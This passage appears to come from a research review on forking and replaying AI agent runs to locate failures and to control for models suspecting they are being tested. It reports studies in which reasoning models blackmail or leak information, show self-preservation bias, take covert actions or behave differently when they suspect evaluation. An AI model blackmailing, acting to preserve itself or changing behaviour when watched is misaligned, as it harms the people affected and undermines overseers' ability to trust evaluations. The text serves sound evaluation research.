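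A causal experiment would leave out the notes, because they give the agent information about events that have not happened yet. The notes account for 37 points here, so even a short message added at the fork could outweigh the effect under study. The system also can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so experimenters studying agents that send email need a simulated mailbox they can reset.

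A snapshot can omit part of an environment's state even if its data is copied exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored with the same random seed behaved identically to one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference.

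Comparing restored copies only with each other would have missed this problem, so the check has to include the original run. We don't know how much such errors matter for real agents, because a fixed program chose the actions in this test and the final result never changed.

Exact replay may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. In a very small test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated four calls to a hosted model with the same seed, and none gave the same text. With such models, experimenters have to compare rates over many continuations.

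### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers have used these methods mostly to find where an agent's task went wrong. Reading finished traces and labelling a cause is simpler, but researchers can then mistake a property of the benchmark for an effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp analysed a safety benchmark in which attacks reach agents by different routes. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks used that route. After adjustment for the type of attack and harm, the odds of success by that route were 1.15 times those for local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

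Who&When is an early benchmark for failure attribution. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), human experts read its 184 failed runs and labelled them over several rounds until they agreed. No one reran the agents to test the labels. Shah puts the best accuracy at naming the labelled step at about 14%. *AgenTracer* instead creates training labels by replaying runs and injecting faults. Its 8-billion-parameter model beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

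High accuracy against such labels may not show that a method can find the decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always choosing the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. Replay could confirm a decisive step, after which the agent could no longer reach the goal, in only 66 of the 596 failures in their own dataset. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and the end of the run was labelled by convention.

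*Who&When Pro* has a stronger basis for calling its labels causal because they come from interventions. It replayed successful runs up to some step, injected an error there and let the agent continue, which produced 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* kept only errors that turned success into failure.

The injected errors are easy to recognise as edits, though. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that reads the reasoning in each step separately, without comparing steps. It found the error in all 311 runs of one agent and 95% of another's. GPT-4.1 read whole runs of the first agent and found the error in 58.8% of them. That agent's recorded reasoning also stopped after the injected error, and judges trained on the labels came to depend on this. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges'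 scores fell by 31 to 99 points, compared with at most 9 for untrained judges.

The most thorough use of forking comes from Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs, with about 331 continuations per run, and estimated its chance of success after each step:

V(h_t) = Pr(success | history h up to step t, remaining budget).

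The drop V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t) measures how much step t lowered the agent's chance of success. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop. It was often unremarkable, such as reading a file before the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. Four judge models read the same runs and named the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the decisive step, and the measured chance of success didn't drop at 66% of the steps they named.

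The 66% is less certain than it looks because, with 16 continuations on each side of a labelled step, a real drop of 10 points would often show up as no drop. The 7 out of 188 also partly reflects how hard the decisive step is to identify. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, and in simulations the full procedure recovered its own decisive step only 28% of the time. The judges still do poorly on a more practical comparison. Restarting at the best measured point would raise expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a step a judge labelled would lower it by 3 to 8 points. These results cover only runs that could be rebuilt exactly, about 74% of those tried.

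Canale and Soulis score models on repairing failed runs, without using labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action, and the score is the agent's success rate after that action minus its success rate after the original action at the same step. The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, gained 51.3 points, though none of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Repairing a run is not always the same as finding the cause of its failure. An agent that misread a policy at step 5 might still succeed if it takes the right action at step 40.

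All these methods would also work if the outcome were a harmful action instead of a failed task. The curve would then show where in a run the agent became likely to cause harm.

### Histories the model did not write

When a fork changes only a tool output, the model still writes all of its own turns, both before and after the fork. Replaying later steps to measure a direct effect can add turns that the model would not have written in that context. In the invented example, the placeholder arm would contain a second search that the model might never have made after reading a placeholder.

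Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested the effect of such transplants in scenarios where reasoning models sometimes blackmail someone or leak information. They inserted sentences meant to discourage this behaviour, such as an expression of doubt. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context all had effects close to zero. The researchers also sampled many continuations at the same point and chose one that expressed the intended idea. Sentences chosen this way had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

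A model's next words depend only on the text before them, not on where that text came from, so any difference in effect between resampled and handwritten sentences must come from the sentences themselves. A resampled sentence fits the preceding argument and may also make a more specific point than a handwritten one, so the comparison varies content as well as plausibility. Whichever explains the difference, a handwritten edit that has no effect is weak evidence that the idea it expresses has no effect either.

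After researchers delete a sentence, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer came back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no influence on the decision to blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more influence.

Models also process their own text differently from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that chat-trained models had three to four times lower entropy on text they had written themselves, meaning they spread their probability over fewer possible next tokens. Transplanted steps could therefore make an agent's later choices more variable, even if the steps' content is harmless. Giving both arms the same amount of text the agent didn't write would help control for this.

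Some models can detect alterations to their history. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted statements into a model's history as if the model had written them, though they contradicted its usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of these insertions and never flagged genuine text. With stronger prompting, it identified 95% of the altered reasoning. It also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the insertion, so asking a model whether its history looks genuine will miss part of the effect.

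In agent transcripts, detection of inserted messages depended heavily on superficial cues. The software that reloaded saved conversations had added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited those tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed how often it said this, which is another reason to pass the unaltered arm of a fork through the same saving and loading software. Models that were only asked to continue a conversation almost never mentioned an insertion.

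### When the control reveals the test

An altered output can also make the model suspect that it is being tested. For instance, a search tool that returns a blank page for an ordinary query looks artificial. If the agent then refuses more often, the cause could be its suspicion rather than the missing content.

A model may suspect a test more often in one arm of an experiment than in another. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) compared episodes in which a model was told it was being monitored with unmonitored episodes. Before any special training, the model raised the possibility of a test in 25% of monitored sales episodes and 10% of unmonitored ones. In a programming task, the rates were 16% and 17%. If suspicion affected the model's behaviour only when the model wrote it down, it could explain a difference in behaviour of roughly 15 points between the two sales conditions and almost none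 in the programming task.

However, the rate of written suspicion is only a minimum for how often a model suspects a test. When asked directly, the same model called nearly every episode an evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates of written suspicion and also warns that they are only a minimum. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore measures both what models mention unprompted and whether they can tell tests from real use when asked. Its examples of real use are records of the institute's own staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent.

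Researchers disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which such edits had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. Both studies edited the models' reasoning, so the effects might have been small partly because the edits didn't fit the rest of that reasoning.

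The type of suspicion may matter too, and averaging over types could hide opposite effects. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, distinguished thoughts that the user was testing the model's ability from thoughts that the user was testing its limits. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when it had the first kind of thought. They then inserted such thoughts into runs that had none, and 10 of 11 insertions moved compliance in the predicted direction.

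Steering a model's activations can suppress its awareness of being tested without editing any text. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing awareness left one model's self-preservation rate nearly unchanged. This is weak evidence that awareness doesn't matter, because words indicating awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the model's answers before steering. Steering in the opposite direction raised that figure only to 5.2%, but lowered the self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Written awareness is too rare to explain that drop, so either the model became suspicious without writing it down, or the steering changed its behaviour in some other way.

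Some of the harm that appears when researchers suppress a model's evaluation awareness may come from weakening refusal directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that the direction used to suppress awareness overlaps with the model's representation of refusal. An adjusted intervention kept awareness suppressed but partly restored refusals. Researchers who use steering as a control therefore need to check for this overlap.

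A simpler approach is to discard runs in which the model mentions a test, as *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) does. This can bias a comparison between arms. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 blatant requests and 50 of 100 subtle ones, whether it gets real outputs or placeholders. Its refusal rate is 70% in both arms. If placeholders make it mention a test on 40 of the blatant requests, and it refuses 90% of those, discarding these runs leaves 54 + 50 = 104 refusals out of 160, or 65%. The placeholders then appear to lower the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, although they have no effect on it.

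An experimenter would avoid this bias by keeping every run and varying suspicion on purpose. They would test real and placeholder outputs, each with and without a plain statement that the run is a test. If the placeholder works mainly by arousing suspicion, its effect should shrink when both the real and placeholder runs include that statement.
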